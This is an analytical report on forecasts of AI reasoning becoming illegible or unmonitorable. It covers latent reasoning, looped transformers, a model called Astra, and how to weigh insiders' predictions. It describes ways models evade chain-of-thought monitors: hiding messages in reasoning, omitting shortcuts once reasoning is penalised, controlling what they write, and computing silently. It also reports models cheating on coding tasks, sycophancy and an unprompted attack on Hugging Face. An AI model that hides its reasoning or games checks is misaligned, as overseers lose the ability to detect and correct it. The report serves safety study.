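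- **Alien reasoning:** the words are ordinary, but human experts can't follow the concepts.

For all three, the unreadable part counts only if it helps the model perform better. R1's odd fragments wouldn't count if deleting them left its answers no worse. The OpenAI researcher's prediction had no such condition.

### Latent reasoning

The best-known date for latent reasoning comes from *AI 2027*, a story that Kokotajlo's team published in April 2025. In it, a company called OpenBrain has thousands of AI researchers at work by March 2027. One of their breakthroughs is a model that passes its activations back to its own early layers, so it no longer depends on written notes. The accompanying technical explanation makes a weaker forecast, that the balance of costs and benefits for this design will look much better by April 2027. A company could find the design attractive well before it had a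 working model, so the weaker forecast could come true even if the story's did not.

The team gave no probability for either. They described the events of 2027 as roughly their median guess and thought progress could plausibly be up to about five times slower or faster. In July 2025 they pushed back by a year and a half their median date for AI that outperforms the best human programmers. Automated researchers invent latent reasoning in the story, so its date should presumably be later too, but readers have to make that adjustment themselves.

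Kokotajlo had worked at OpenAI, but this was mostly an outsider's forecast. The team wrote that, as far as they knew, no leading company had put the idea into its frontier models, and they illustrated it with a 2024 paper from Meta. They allowed that models might instead learn an efficient artificial language, or that companies might train English reasoning to look nice, which could teach models to hide messages in it. They also thought it possible that the first AIs to automate AI research would still reason in mostly honest English.

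Metaculus and Manifold have both hosted forecasting questions about latent reasoning. Metaculus' *When will an AI model using neuralese recurrence be first released* (2025) is about the date of the first public release. The other three questions are on Manifold, where people bet play money. *By what date will at least one SOTA reasoning model use neuralese?* ("SOTA" means state of the art) belongs to the same set as the definitions of unreadable text above. *By which date will the state-of-the-art LLM use latent space* is about the best language model rather than one of the best. *Will a SotA AI model be trained to think in "neuralese"* uses a much looser definition.

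| Question | Date of figures | Forecasters | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, first public release | August 2025 | 13 | 25% by September 2026, 50% by June 2027, 75% by September 2028 |
| Manifold, at least one leading model | December 2025 | 7 | 5% by January 2026, 22% by July 2026, 38% by January 2027, 50% by July 2027, 87% by January 2030 |
| Manifold, loose definition | February 2026 | 22 | 70% by the end of 2030 |
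| Manifold, the best model | April 2026 | 16 | 39% by January 2027, 57% by January 2028, 65% by January 2029 |

The question about at least one leading model has the most careful definition. The model's design must let activations pass through some part of the network an arbitrary number of times without being converted into a word fragment or other discrete symbol. A model that looped its layers a small, fixed number of times before each word apparently wouldn't count. Garbled text alone wouldn't count either, but a model that wrote readable text while also feeding activations back to itself would. The model must also be among the three to five best and in real use, by the public or inside a lab. Secret use inside a lab wouldn't settle the question until outsiders found out.

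These prices are weak evidence because so few people traded. The 22% and 38% figures come from bets by seven people, and the sums involved were smaller than the 1,000 units of play money that Manifold offers each new user. A question from the same set, *By what date will encoded reasoning via steganography be demonstrated*, showed 50% for all nine dates, from January 2026 to January 2030. Almost certainly nobody had traded and 50% was just the starting value, but a reader in November 2025 could have quoted it as an even chance of a demonstration within two months.

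The prices also seem inconsistent. The loose question is priced 17 points lower than the strict one, even though it has almost a year longer to resolve as yes. It would also probably resolve as yes if people couldn't follow a model's thinking for almost any reason, including text that became unintelligible during training. One trader complained that the boundary was fuzzy, and the question's creator agreed. Only the loose question requires a model that millions of people use, but that seems unlikely to explain such a large gap. With so few traders, differences of this size mean little.

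*Will early transformative AIs primarily use text?*, by Anthropic researcher Fabien Roger, is about the first publicly announced system that speeds up AI progress thirtyfold, rather than a calendar date. Such a system counts as using text if it performs no more than 100,000 operations in a row without passing the result through words that at least some people can understand. GPT-3, a model from 2020, needs about 400 operations in a row to produce one word fragment, so the limit is equivalent to the operations GPT-3 performs to produce 250 fragments.

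A safety team may care more about whether reasoning is readable when AI becomes that powerful than about whether it is readable in 2027. But Roger's definition doesn't require the text to be honest, and the market is tiny. The price fell from 56% in May 2025 to 47% in December. Only one more person had joined by then, and about 25 units of play money had changed hands, so the fall may reflect one person's opinion.

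### Readable text that reveals less

The forum user who made the 99% prediction saw it as a rough stand-in for whether older models could monitor newer ones on tasks that need written reasoning. Another forum user thought monitoring could fail much sooner than legibility. This user expected that by 2026 some models would carry out multi-step plans that GPT-4o couldn't predict from their chains of thought, even though these would still be in ordinary language.

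The user gave the example of an AI that does safety research and keeps notes on how training data can go wrong. A note that certain data is vulnerable to a particular attack unless it has a certain property is equally useful for preventing the attack and for carrying it out. A monitor can read every word of the note but can't tell from it whether the note is meant to help prevent the attack or carry it out.

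The July 2025 position paper by Korbak and colleagues has more insider authors than any other statement here. Of its 41 authors, 22 worked at OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Anthropic. Korbak and colleagues called monitorability fragile and described four ways developers could lose it.

- Much more reinforcement learning could make the text drift away from readable English.
- Developers could reward or penalise the reasoning itself, for example to make it shorter or less offensive. Models might then write what scores well and not what they are actually doing.
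- Rewarding final answers that look good could change the reasoning indirectly, because largely the same weights produce both.
- New designs could let models reason in their activations.

The list covers all three events, but the paper gives no dates or probabilities. That probably helped so many people agree to it, since someone who expected trouble in 2026 and someone who expected it in 2035 could both accept the word "fragile". Pachocki signed it, as did Kokotajlo, who had published a scenario three months earlier in which latent reasoning arrived in March 2027.

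In his November 2025 talk *Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety*, Korbak, then at OpenAI, repeated the paper's argument that transformers need a legible chain of thought for sufficiently difficult tasks. He thought people sometimes overstated the problem of misleading reasoning because researchers tested it on tasks that models could do without writing anything down. He also named four threats to monitoring, again without dates. His claim depends on which tasks are "sufficiently difficult", and that changes as models improve, because a newer model may not need to write out its reasoning for a task that required it before.

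That is one of three reasons Pachocki gave in September 2026 for why OpenAI was becoming less able to rely on monitoring. Better pretraining (the stage in which they learn from existing text) had made models much smarter even without written reasoning. Models had also become better at reasoning about their own reasoning and manipulating it. And their reasoning was increasingly mixed with tool use and with messages to people and other AIs. OpenAI has to supervise many of those messages, which makes it harder to leave the reasoning unsupervised.

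Pachocki had better access than anyone else quoted here, since he could see OpenAI's internal tests of its newest models. He described a decline already under way and told reporters it would continue, but he gave no date by which monitoring would fail. None of his three reasons involves gibberish or a new architecture. He hoped OpenAI could reverse some of the decline, for example by training monitors that read a model's activations as well as its text.

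*Astra is hard to monitor*, an outsider's forum post that month about OpenAI's newest model, predicted that within a year chain-of-thought monitoring would very probably be unable to do the job OpenAI was using it for. The forecast has a deadline and something close to a probability. But it doesn't include a test of whether monitoring still does that job, and OpenAI could change the job in the meantime.

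The main statements, leaving out the forecasting sites, look like this in order of date.

| Date | Forecaster | Inside access | Event | Deadline | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probably spring 2025 | Author of the 99% prediction | Unknown | Topics stay recognisable to older models | Models trained up to the end of 2026 | 70% |
| April 2025 | *AI 2027* | One author formerly at OpenAI | Latent reasoning becomes attractive | April 2027 | None |
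| About June 2025 | Unnamed researcher | OpenAI employee | Illegible text | About a year | None |
| July 2025 | Korbak and colleagues | 22 of 41 authors at three leading labs | Any loss of monitorability | None | None |
| September 2026 | Pachocki | OpenAI's chief scientist | Monitoring gets harder | None | None |
| September 2026 | *Astra is hard to monitor* | None apparent | Monitoring can't do its present job | September 2027 | "Very high" |

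Among current lab employees, only the anonymous one gave a deadline. Anonymity may have made it easier to be specific, but it also means nobody can look up the researcher's earlier predictions.

Preventing one of these events can make another more likely. Suppose a company notices its models' reasoning turning into gibberish and starts to reward readable English. The reasoning becomes legible again, so the OpenAI researcher's prediction fails. But Korbak and colleagues warn that supervising the reasoning directly could make it a less faithful account of how the model reaches its decisions. A safety team that tracked only legibility would miss this risk.

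### Why some people expect early dates and others late ones

#### The case for early dates

Text can carry much less information than a model's activations. *AI 2027* compares a model that has to write everything down to a person with short-term memory loss who has to keep taking notes. A word fragment chosen from a vocabulary of 100,000 carries at most log₂(100,000), or about 16.6 bits. An internal state of 4,000 numbers at 16 bits each can hold 64,000 bits, nearly 3,900 times as much. These figures are maximum capacities, and most of the extra information may be useless to the model's next step.

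The other technical argument is that latent reasoning's disadvantage in training compute is shrinking. In pretraining, a transformer can learn to predict every word of a sentence in parallel, because the whole sentence is already known. Latent reasoning loses this advantage, since each step needs activations from the previous step. In reinforcement learning, a model has to produce its answer one piece at a time anyway. *Reinforcement learning scaling might incentivise hidden reasoning*, a forum post, argues that the model might as well pass activations between steps at this stage too.

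To illustrate how much this could matter with invented numbers, suppose latent reasoning triples the cost of pretraining and leaves the cost of reinforcement learning unchanged. If a company spends 100 units on pretraining and 1 on reinforcement learning, its total cost rises from 101 to 301, roughly threefold. If it spends 1 unit on each, the total doubles. If it spends 1 on pretraining and 9 on reinforcement learning, the total rises by 20%. Companies have been shifting toward reinforcement learning. They used to use around a hundred times as much computing power for pretraining as for later training, but xAI's 2025 announcement of Grok 4 seemed to imply roughly equal amounts.

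Competition could then spread the design quickly. If reasoning in activations made one lab's models much more capable, its rivals would find it hard to stay with text for the sake of safety. But how fast other labs would follow a breakthrough doesn't help predict when it would happen.

#### The case for late dates

Training cost is also the main argument for a late date, and Kokotajlo's team thought it was probably why no leading company had adopted latent reasoning by 2025. Researchers have known since the 1990s that networks that feed their activations back into themselves are hard to train stably. Meta's researchers avoided part of the cost by converting an ordinary transformer after pretraining, but the converted model's test scores weren't good enough to persuade anyone to switch. Models also learn to reason from huge amounts of human writing, and no comparable collection of activations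 exists.

Readable reasoning also has commercial value. Engineers use it to find out why a model ignored an instruction, and some methods for teaching models to refuse dangerous requests train them on written reasoning. This should delay a switch to unreadable reasoning if the performance gain is small, but probably not if it is large. The leading labs already hide the raw text from customers, so most of the benefit goes to their own staff, who could give it up without customers noticing much difference.

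People disagree about whether garbled text helps a model at all. If strange wording packs more reasoning into fewer words, more training should produce more of it. In *The unintelligibility is ours*, a forum discussion of OpenAI's o3 model, one participant doubts that it does, because o3 sometimes repeated the same word several times in a row, which is inefficient. On this view, o3's style drifted because nothing in training encouraged it to write like a person. Another comment compares such text to private notes in a shorthand that has evolved until nobody else can read it. If that is right, garbling could appear in one model and disappear in the next as companies change their training methods, and there may be no lasting trend towards it.

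These arguments give much less reason to expect a delay in the loss of monitorability that Pachocki described. Training cost is an obstacle to latent reasoning because a lab would have to deliberately build a new architecture. But his models were becoming harder to monitor as a side effect of ordinary improvement, so a lab would have to make a deliberate effort to stop the decline. The commercial value of readable reasoning gives only weak protection, because an engineer can often debug a model from reasoning that omits its motives.

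## What happened to readable reasoning and how the predictions score

By December 2026 people could still read most of what leading models wrote while reasoning, but the text revealed less about the models' behaviour than it had a year earlier. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, a leading model, also reportedly did somewhat more of its thinking in its activations. In mid-2025 an anonymous OpenAI researcher had predicted that reasoning would stay readable for "about a year". The prediction was wrong in that the text did not become illegible, though a grader who reads it generously might give it some credit.

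### Legibility

In *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought*, Jose (2025) graded how legible 14 models' reasoning was. DeepSeek's R1 and R1-Zero and another open model, QwQ, often drifted into nonsensical phrases, random words and non-English characters, then gave coherent final answers. The reasoning of Anthropic's Claude models was easier to read. Among models trained in the same way, larger ones tended to reason less legibly, and legibility fell on harder questions. Both patterns fitted the OpenAI researcher's prediction, since companies were building larger models and giving them harder problems.

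Jose also checked whether the garbled text helped the models. Cutting off the reasoning where it fell below a legibility threshold reduced accuracy by 53%, so the models apparently benefited from the part people couldn't follow. But removing part of a model's reasoning might reduce accuracy whether or not that part was legible. Jose leaves open whether the gibberish carries hidden meaning or is a useless leftover from training.

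Some people who had used R1 a lot disputed the result, because the reasoning they saw was usually ordinary prose. Their doubts are supported by an oddity in the scores. DeepSeek had trained R1 on readable examples because R1-Zero was hard to follow, yet Jose rated the two almost equally illegible, at 4.30 and 4.59. Critics suspected that the companies hosting the models had run them badly, though others thought Jose's follow-up showed this couldn't be the whole explanation.

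The two sides also disagree about Claude. Anthropic reportedly supervised its models' written reasoning directly until the Claude 4.5 generation, and later models were trained partly on text from earlier ones. If so, Claude's tidy English is weak evidence of how models reason when a company doesn't supervise their reasoning. But models from many other companies also write fairly plain English, and OpenAI's o3 may be an outlier.

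Some of OpenAI's later models kept a few of o3's odd habits. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found that 0.55% of the tokens in GPT-5.3-Codex's reasoning were in non-Latin scripts, compared with 0.016% for GPT-5. That is a 34-fold increase, but still only about one token in 180, and the foreign words often made sense in context. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* described models' reasoning as generally interpretable and easy to monitor, though outsiders mostly can't verify this.

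### Monitorability

OpenAI's December 2025 study used 13 evaluations in 24 test environments. In some evaluations, the researchers changed the model's situation, such as by adding a hint to a question, and checked whether a monitor could tell from the chain of thought why the model's behaviour had changed. In others, the model worked on problems with only a few valid solutions, and the monitor had to identify which one the model had followed. In the rest, the monitor had to predict a property of the result, such as whether the model had cheated on a coding task.

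Most leading models were fairly monitorable. Reading the chain of thought worked much better than watching only actions and final answers in almost every setting, and models that thought for longer were easier to monitor. But the reasoning helped monitors very little in a test of sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear).

The same study contained an early sign that models' reasoning could become harder to monitor. OpenAI trained a family of models with pretraining compute that varied a hundredfold, gave them all the same kind of reinforcement learning, and compared them at equal levels of ability. A smaller model that thought for longer could often match a larger one that thought briefly, and it was easier to monitor. OpenAI calls the extra compute needed to use the smaller model a "monitorability tax". A likely reason is that a larger model does more computation for each token it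 writes, so it can do more of its reasoning without writing it out. OpenAI trained each model only once, and one of them was well off the trend. But someone forecasting in December 2025 could have weighed this result against the reassuring one from the two reinforcement learning runs and expected some decline in monitorability.

In March 2026 OpenAI reported on controllability, its term for how well a model can follow instructions about its own chain of thought. Low scores are reassuring because a model with good control might be able to leave things out of its reasoning. The researchers created more than 13,000 tasks by combining problems from existing benchmarks with instructions such as using only lowercase letters. *Reasoning Models Struggle to Control their Chains of Thought*, the conference paper, gives the example of reasoning about genetics without using the word "chromosome". Claude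 Sonnet 4.5 complied with instructions of this kind only 5% of the time.

All 13 models scored between 0.1% and 15.4%. More reinforcement learning seemed to lower scores, and in one small open model the score fell more than tenfold during training. OpenAI concluded that control was unlikely to be a major risk to monitoring at the time, but said it didn't know why the scores were so low or whether they would stay low.

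Scores for control over the chain of thought rose within six months. OpenAI's system card for Astra, as quoted in *Astra is hard to monitor*, compares three models on chains of thought between 750 and 1,250 tokens long. GPT-5.5 Thinking followed the instructions 1.7% of the time, GPT-5.6 Sol 16.1% and Astra 60.9%. Korbak, who co-wrote the March study, wrote that control had increased over the course of reinforcement learning, which hadn't happened with earlier models. The March result may also have depended on which models the researchers tested. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, points out that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro had stronger control than any model current in the autumn, and that nobody knew this when Gemini 3.1 Pro came out because the test didn't exist yet.

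Cheng also quotes Google's October 2026 safety card for Gemini 4 Argon, which describes a small training run, not part of any product, where a penalty for taking shortcuts also covered the model's written reasoning. During training, signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions increased by 26%, while words about shortcuts in its reasoning fell by 61%. The share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run where the grading process couldn't see the reasoning, the model mentioned shortcuts about as often at the end as at the start, so the penalty probably caused the drop in mentions.

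At the end, the model still mentioned nearly two-thirds of its shortcuts, presumably in fewer words. This is good evidence for the warning in Korbak and colleagues' 2025 position paper about rewarding or penalising the reasoning itself. The size of the effect probably varies a lot. OpenAI disclosed that it accidentally graded the reasoning of several released models, including GPT-5.4 Thinking, and found no clear loss of monitorability.

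In November OpenAI studied what affects its two proxies for monitorability. Models got better at solving problems without a chain of thought with some changes in architecture and with better pretraining, as measured by perplexity (how well a model predicts text). Reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models could increase models' control over their chain of thought. OpenAI bases its expectation that monitoring will get harder with scale on these results.

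draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, collects more evidence for the link between perplexity and unwritten reasoning and asks every leading lab to publish both figures. This would help forecasters a lot, because labs track perplexity closely and its trend could stand in for the one that monitorability lacks. The link is still indirect, because a model that can solve a problem silently may write out its reasoning anyway.

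Outside testers have reached a similar conclusion. When UK AISI tested leading models before release, it found that many of the properties that make models monitorable were weakening, some faster than it had anticipated (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*).

The decline may be partly reversible. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, describe an extra training stage that rewards a chain of thought for being informative about the model's own output, without using a monitor or labelled examples. They tried it on three test models that other researchers' methods had made less monitorable, and monitorability improved in all three. Nobody has yet shown that this works on a model like Astra.

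### GPT-6 Astra

On 1 September 2026, two days before Astra's release, The Information's *OpenAI Technique in ‘Astra’ Model Sparks Security Concerns* reported that a new technique had improved the model's performance but would make it reveal less of its thinking. The technique was recurrent depth, also known as a looped transformer.

In an ordinary transformer with 100 layers, each token passes through layers 1 to 100 once before the model outputs the next token. A looped transformer might send the output of layer 60 back to layer 41 and run those 20 layers again before continuing. This adds 20 layers' worth of computation without adding weights. Kahn (2026), in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model*, reports that looped transformers have matched ordinary ones in studies while using 50% to 90% less computing power. This saving is a strong commercial reason to use them.

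Astra still writes a chain of thought, but some of the coverage made the change sound larger than it was. Semafor's *OpenAI’s new Astra model has private thoughts* (2026) introduced neuralese to explain the change, and Kahn wrote that a looped model's only natural-language output is its final answer. Raschka, who writes about how language models work, explains that reusing layers adds hidden computation before the next token, just as extra ordinary layers would. A model that does more computation before each token may need to write fewer steps, but the same is true of any larger model.

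Pachocki replied about four hours after the story appeared. He wrote that depth was within a factor of two of GPT-4 and that he wanted to prevent "a race into unmonitorability kicked off by confused reporting". He agreed that monitoring was getting worse, but said the reasons didn't depend on architecture.

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with the model on 3 September, confirmed that Astra was less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra was less likely to include incriminating information in its chain of thought and better at controlling what it wrote there. OpenAI stressed that the most worrying results came largely from tests where it had told Astra to avoid detection, and that it had found no sign of reasoning hidden inside unrelated text. It also considered Astra better aligned than Sol. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as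 many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol.

*Astra is hard to monitor* objects that some of OpenAI's evidence for Astra's good behaviour came from monitoring its chain of thought. If that reasoning has become less revealing, fewer flags could mean that Astra misbehaves less or that its misbehaviour is harder to detect. The author finds the results based on Astra's actions more convincing, though they have problems too.

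The harshest reaction came before Pachocki replied. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research wrote that the news, if true, "may be the single worst development for AI security/safety to date", as Hashim reported. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, thought OpenAI seemed to have crossed one of the industry's few red lines. According to Kahn, several experts worried less about Astra itself than that other companies would copy looping if it saves money, and might use many more loops. Kokotajlo made this point to Pachocki and asked him to lead work on an industry standard.

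Critics also had a recent example of readable reasoning being useful. In July 2026 OpenAI's models had attacked the AI company Hugging Face without anyone telling them to, and investigators relied heavily on the models' chains of thought to work out what had happened. Constantin (2026), in *Astra appears to think without showing its work*, adds that the 2025 position paper Pachocki signed had asked developers to measure and report monitorability. Under the European Union's code of practice for AI companies, developers report this to the EU's AI Office.

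Some critics softened their view after hearing the depth figure. Thomas Larsen, of Kokotajlo's AI Futures Project, first wrote that neuralese had arrived before the March 2027 date in *AI 2027*. He then called the clarification "great news", because it suggested only a minor increase in hidden reasoning. He changed his grade for a published forecast within a few hours because of one insider's number that outsiders couldn't check.

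It is still unclear why Astra became harder to monitor. Korbak attributed this to a jump in intelligence, and reported that control over the chain of thought had been strongly correlated with unwritten reasoning across several generations of OpenAI's models. *Astra is hard to monitor* argues that the decline is too large for a jump in intelligence alone to explain. UK AISI estimated that Astra could do mathematics problems that would take a person about 30 minutes without writing anything down, when the author would have expected 5 to 9 minutes from its general ability. It warned that Astra may have seen some of the test problems in training, which would make the estimate too high.

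Redwood Research's *An operationalization of opaque serial depth* also says that the cause is unclear, but that the public evidence is consistent with architecture contributing significantly. OpenAI could settle the question by training two similar models, one with loops and one without, and publishing how monitorable each is.

### Opaque serial depth

Researchers have only recently tried to define what Pachocki's "factor of two" refers to. In *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) proposed measuring the longest computation a model can do without passing through an interpretable step, such as a written word. All three work at Google DeepMind.

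Only steps that have to happen one after another count. For example, adding eight numbers takes seven additions, but a computer can add them in pairs, then add the pairs, then add the two remaining totals. That takes three rounds, or log₂ 8. Redwood Research used this idea to work out an approximate formula for a standard transformer:

depth ≈ L × (4⌈log₂ d⌉ + ⌈log₂ n⌉ + 17)

L is the number of layers, d is the width (how many numbers the model uses to represent each token), and n is the length of the text in tokens. The brackets mean rounding up. A hypothetical model with 100 layers and a width of 8,192, processing a text of 131,072 tokens, has a depth of 100 × (52 + 17 + 17), or 8,600.

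| Imaginary model | Opaque serial depth |
|---|---|
| 100 layers, reasons in text | 8,600 |
| Same, but runs 50 of its layers twice | 12,900 |
| Same, but runs all of its layers twice | 17,200 |
| Same, but takes 1,000 reasoning steps in its activations | 8,600,000 |

The first model's depth stays the same however much reasoning it writes, because the count of depth restarts with each written token. In the last model the count never restarts, so depth grows with every step.

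No open model that reasons in text has a depth above 17,000, according to Redwood Research. The group doesn't know the figures for closed models but would be surprised if any had more than twice that. Pachocki's figure therefore rules out anything like the last row, but a meaningful change is still possible, because depth has grown so slowly that even a doubling would equal years of ordinary scaling.

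A limit on loops may also be less strict than it looks. *Recurrent KV cache sharing may undermine the bounded depth* discusses a published looped design in which the early passes over one token can read the results of later passes over previous tokens. A chain of hidden computation can then continue from token to token and grow with the length of the text, even if the model never makes more than ten passes per token. It isn't publicly known whether Astra works this way, or whether Pachocki's figure would include such a chain.

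Companies can calculate depth before they train a model, which makes it useful for deciding what to build, whereas monitorability tests require a finished model. But depth measures how much a model could do silently, and a model may not use all of it. Redwood Research's version also treats text as interpretable if the model originally learned it from human language, even when later training has made it illegible, so it would miss the failure that the OpenAI researcher predicted. Redwood Research also wants companies to publish a policy on risky architectures, including what evidence would persuade them that a design is safe to monitor and how they weigh monitorability against performance.

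### Scoring the predictions

#### Garbled text

The prediction that leading models' reasoning would become illegible by about June 2026 was wrong. Garbled passages still occur, but no leading lab has reported being unable to read its models' reasoning.

A forum user gave a 70% chance that older models would understand the topics in 99% of new models' reasoning. That prediction will probably prove right, for a penalty of 0.09, against 0.49 if it fails. But nobody appears to have run the test, and the prediction covers models trained until the end of 2026.

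#### Latent reasoning

Manifold's market on the best language model has loose criteria. To qualify, the model must process an internal result at least once more with the same weights before it writes another token, and it can mix hidden and written reasoning. The market's creator confirmed in November 2025 that models with looped blocks qualify. Manifold still listed the question as open on 19 April 2026, more than four months before Astra's release, and there is no clear record that it has resolved since.

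Under these rules, the market should probably resolve yes for all three dates. Its creator would have to accept the report about Astra, which Hashim notes Pachocki did not deny, and judge that Astra was the best model on reasoning tests at some point before 1 January 2027. The April prices of 39%, 57% and 65% would then have Brier scores of 0.37, 0.18 and 0.12. Their average is 0.23, barely better than the 0.25 from predicting 50% each time, and all three scores depend on the same event.

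The stricter Manifold market, on whether at least one leading model uses neuralese, would probably resolve the other way, to No, for January 2027. A small, fixed number of loops apparently doesn't count there, and OpenAI seems to have kept Astra's loops limited, so the same model could count as latent reasoning in one market but not the other. The stricter market's 38% forecast for that date would then have a squared error of 0.14.

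*AI 2027* has until March 2027, but Astra is still far from the model in its story.

#### Lower monitorability

This prediction has come true, at least at OpenAI, which reported the result for its own model. Pachocki's statement that monitoring would keep getting harder fits everything published in the three months since. But he already knew Astra's results when he made it, so that agreement is only weak evidence that he forecasts well.

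UK AISI made its prediction earlier, in May 2026. *Loss of Oversight*, by Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, drew on 25 interviews with experts, some of them at frontier AI developers, and concluded that the foundations of oversight were likely to erode unless someone intervened. The December results confirm the direction and suggest that the institute expected too slow a decline for some of the properties, the same error that most forecasters of AI capabilities have made. *Astra is hard to monitor* concludes that, as far as its author can tell, nobody predicted a decline this large.

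Some of the four dangers that Korbak and colleagues listed have appeared. Google's training run is a clear case of pressure on the reasoning making it less informative, and Astra is a limited case of a new architecture. Drift away from readable English has been less of a problem so far. The list left out better pretraining, which OpenAI now considers a main cause, even though many of the authors worked at leading labs.

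#### The "about a year" claim

The OpenAI researcher gave no probability, so the table scores the forecast at two assumed values, 60% and 90%. It also uses two deadlines, the end of June 2026 and the middle of September. The September date is about the latest that "about a year" could mean under the 30% margin Mullins allowed in her study of old forecasts.

| What counts as the event | Deadline | Happened? | Brier score at 60% | Brier score at 90% |
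|---|---|---|---|---|
| Garbled text | June | No | 0.36 | 0.81 |
| Garbled text | September | No | 0.36 | 0.81 |
| Latent reasoning, loose Manifold definition | June | No known case | 0.36 | 0.81 |
| Latent reasoning, loose Manifold definition | September | Probably | 0.16 | 0.01 |
| Lower monitorability | June | No clear case | 0.36 | 0.81 |
| Lower monitorability | September | Yes | 0.16 | 0.01 |

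The researcher predicted illegible text, so the first row is the fair way to score the prediction. At either confidence level, the score is worse than the 0.25 that a 50% forecast would get. The better scores require a grader to change the predicted event as well as extend the deadline, and Astra's release only just falls within the extended deadline.

The researcher was right about the general direction, since safety teams lost some of their ability to learn from models' reasoning. Predicting this took some judgement, because OpenAI's studies in December 2025 and March 2026 were mostly reassuring. But many safety researchers already expected a decline, and hardly anyone predicted that monitoring would get easier.

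The researcher was wrong about the mechanism, at least so far. They expected training to turn the text into gibberish, but models instead became able to do more without writing it down and gained more control over what they did write. The forum user came closer, apparently without inside access, by predicting that models would keep writing ordinary language but reveal less about their plans. A safety team that had believed the researcher might have spent the year building tools to translate strange text, which would help little with a model that writes clear English and leaves things out.

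One failed prediction is weak evidence about the forecaster. Suppose a listener thinks the researcher is equally likely to be a good forecaster or a poor one. A good forecaster's 60% predictions come true 60% of the time, and a poor one's come true 30% of the time. After a miss, the probability that the researcher is a poor forecaster rises from 50% to 0.7/(0.7 + 0.4), or 64%. If the researcher was 90% sure, and a poor forecaster's 90% predictions come true 60% of the time, it rises to 80%. Under the generous definition the prediction came true, and the same calculation lowers the probability to 33% for a 60% prediction or 40% for a 90% prediction. The choice of definition therefore determines whether the probability rises or falls.

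It is even weaker evidence about insiders as a group. If The Information also heard from researchers at the labs who were more hopeful, some of them may have forecast the last eighteen months quite well, but nobody recorded the dates they predicted.

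## How to combine and discount several insiders' forecasts

Safety planners can't wait to see which insiders are right, so they have to turn informal remarks into probabilities of their own. They can do this in five steps: put numbers on the words, treat each remark as evidence, allow for selective quotation, count shared information only once, and combine what is left. The arithmetic is simple, but most of the inputs are guesses, and much of the value is in finding out which guesses affect the result.

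### Step 1: Put numbers on the words

"In about a year" can reasonably mean that the speaker sees an even chance of the event within twelve months. If the monthly chance of the event, h, is constant, the chance that it doesn't happen in twelve months is (1 − h)^12. Setting this equal to 0.5 gives h = 1 − 0.5^(1/12), or about 5.6% a month. Other readings of the phrase give very different forecasts.

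| What "about a year" means | Within 6 months | Within 12 months | Within 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even chance by then, same risk every month | 29% | 50% | 75% |
| Even chance by then, risk rising steadily from zero | 16% | 50% | 94% |
| Almost certain (90%) by then | 68% | 90% | 99% |
| Earliest date worth planning for (10%) | 5% | 10% | 19% |

A constant risk is the simplest assumption, but it means that if a year passes and nothing happens, the forecast is still "about a year". The real risk probably varies over time, because models' reasoning changes when a company releases a new model or adopts a new technique. Anyone who believed the report about Astra's new technique should have raised their estimate of the risk more for the next few months than for later ones.

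Words for probability are just as ambiguous as words for time. Before the Bay of Pigs invasion in 1961, the US Joint Chiefs of Staff privately agreed that the plan had about a 30% chance of success. They told President Kennedy in writing only that it had "a fair chance", and he took this to mean the odds were favourable, as Friedman, Baker and colleagues recount. The general who wrote the report had expected people to read the phrase as "not too good".

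Kucharski's *There's a realistic possibility you'll read this* describes an online quiz in which more than 5,000 people estimated the probabilities conveyed by various phrases. Their estimates varied most for "realistic possibility", which official UK guidance defines as a 40–50% chance. They split almost evenly on whether "could happen" or "might happen" conveys a higher probability.

"Likely" is ambiguous in another way. Official scales usually reserve it for probabilities above about 60%, but people also use it for the most probable of several outcomes, even if that probability is small. An engineer who says that models' reasoning will "likely" become unreadable in 2027 may mean only that this is more probable in 2027 than in any other single year.

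Readers understand probability words such as "likely" better when the text also gives numbers. Wintle, Fraser and colleagues found in *Verbal probabilities* that readers' interpretations matched the intended meaning 66% of the time when the text included a numerical range, and 32% of the time when it didn't. A reporter who asks an insider for a percentage can therefore prevent a lot of misunderstanding, but not all of it.

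### Step 2: Treat the remark as evidence

If the OpenAI researcher meant a 50% chance, a listener needn't adopt 50% too. *Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts* (Lichtendahl, Grushka-Cockayne and colleagues, 2017) quotes a 1974 paper by Morris on this point. An expert's probability represents what the expert knows, but "to the decision maker, the probability assessment is information". A listener should adopt an expert's figure outright if the expert is calibrated, knows everything the listener knows, and is the only expert available. No lab insider has a public record long enough to establish that they are calibrated.

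Without such a record, the listener can estimate how often insiders would make this remark if the event was coming and how often if it wasn't. Suppose her estimates are 60% and 30%. The likelihood ratio is 60/30, or 2, so she doubles her odds. If she started at 20%, her odds go from 1:4 to 2:4, a probability of 33%. Adopting the researcher's 50% would have meant multiplying her odds by 4.

The weight an insider's prediction of trouble deserves depends only on the ratio of how often they predict trouble when it is coming to how often they predict it when it isn't. An insider who predicts trouble 90% of the time whether or not it is coming has a ratio of 1, so the listener learns nothing from the prediction. One who predicts it 6% of the time when it is coming and 1% when it isn't has a ratio of 6. The commercial and political motives that push insiders towards early dates raise the false-alarm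 rate and so lower the ratio.

An insider's reassurance is also evidence. Under the same assumptions, if an insider could have raised the alarm but didn't, the likelihood ratio is 0.4/0.7, or about 0.57, which lowers a probability of 20% to about 13%.

### Step 3: Allow for selective quotation

The ratio of 2 assumes that the listener hears from one insider picked at random. A reporter may instead talk to many and print the most alarming answer. If n people answer independently and the reporter prints any one alarm, the ratio becomes

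(1 − 0.4^n) / (1 − 0.7^n)

The top line is the chance of at least one alarm if the event is coming, and the bottom line is the chance of at least one if it isn't.

| Staff the reporter heard from | Likelihood ratio | A starting 20% becomes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.00 | 33% |
| 2 | 1.65 | 29% |
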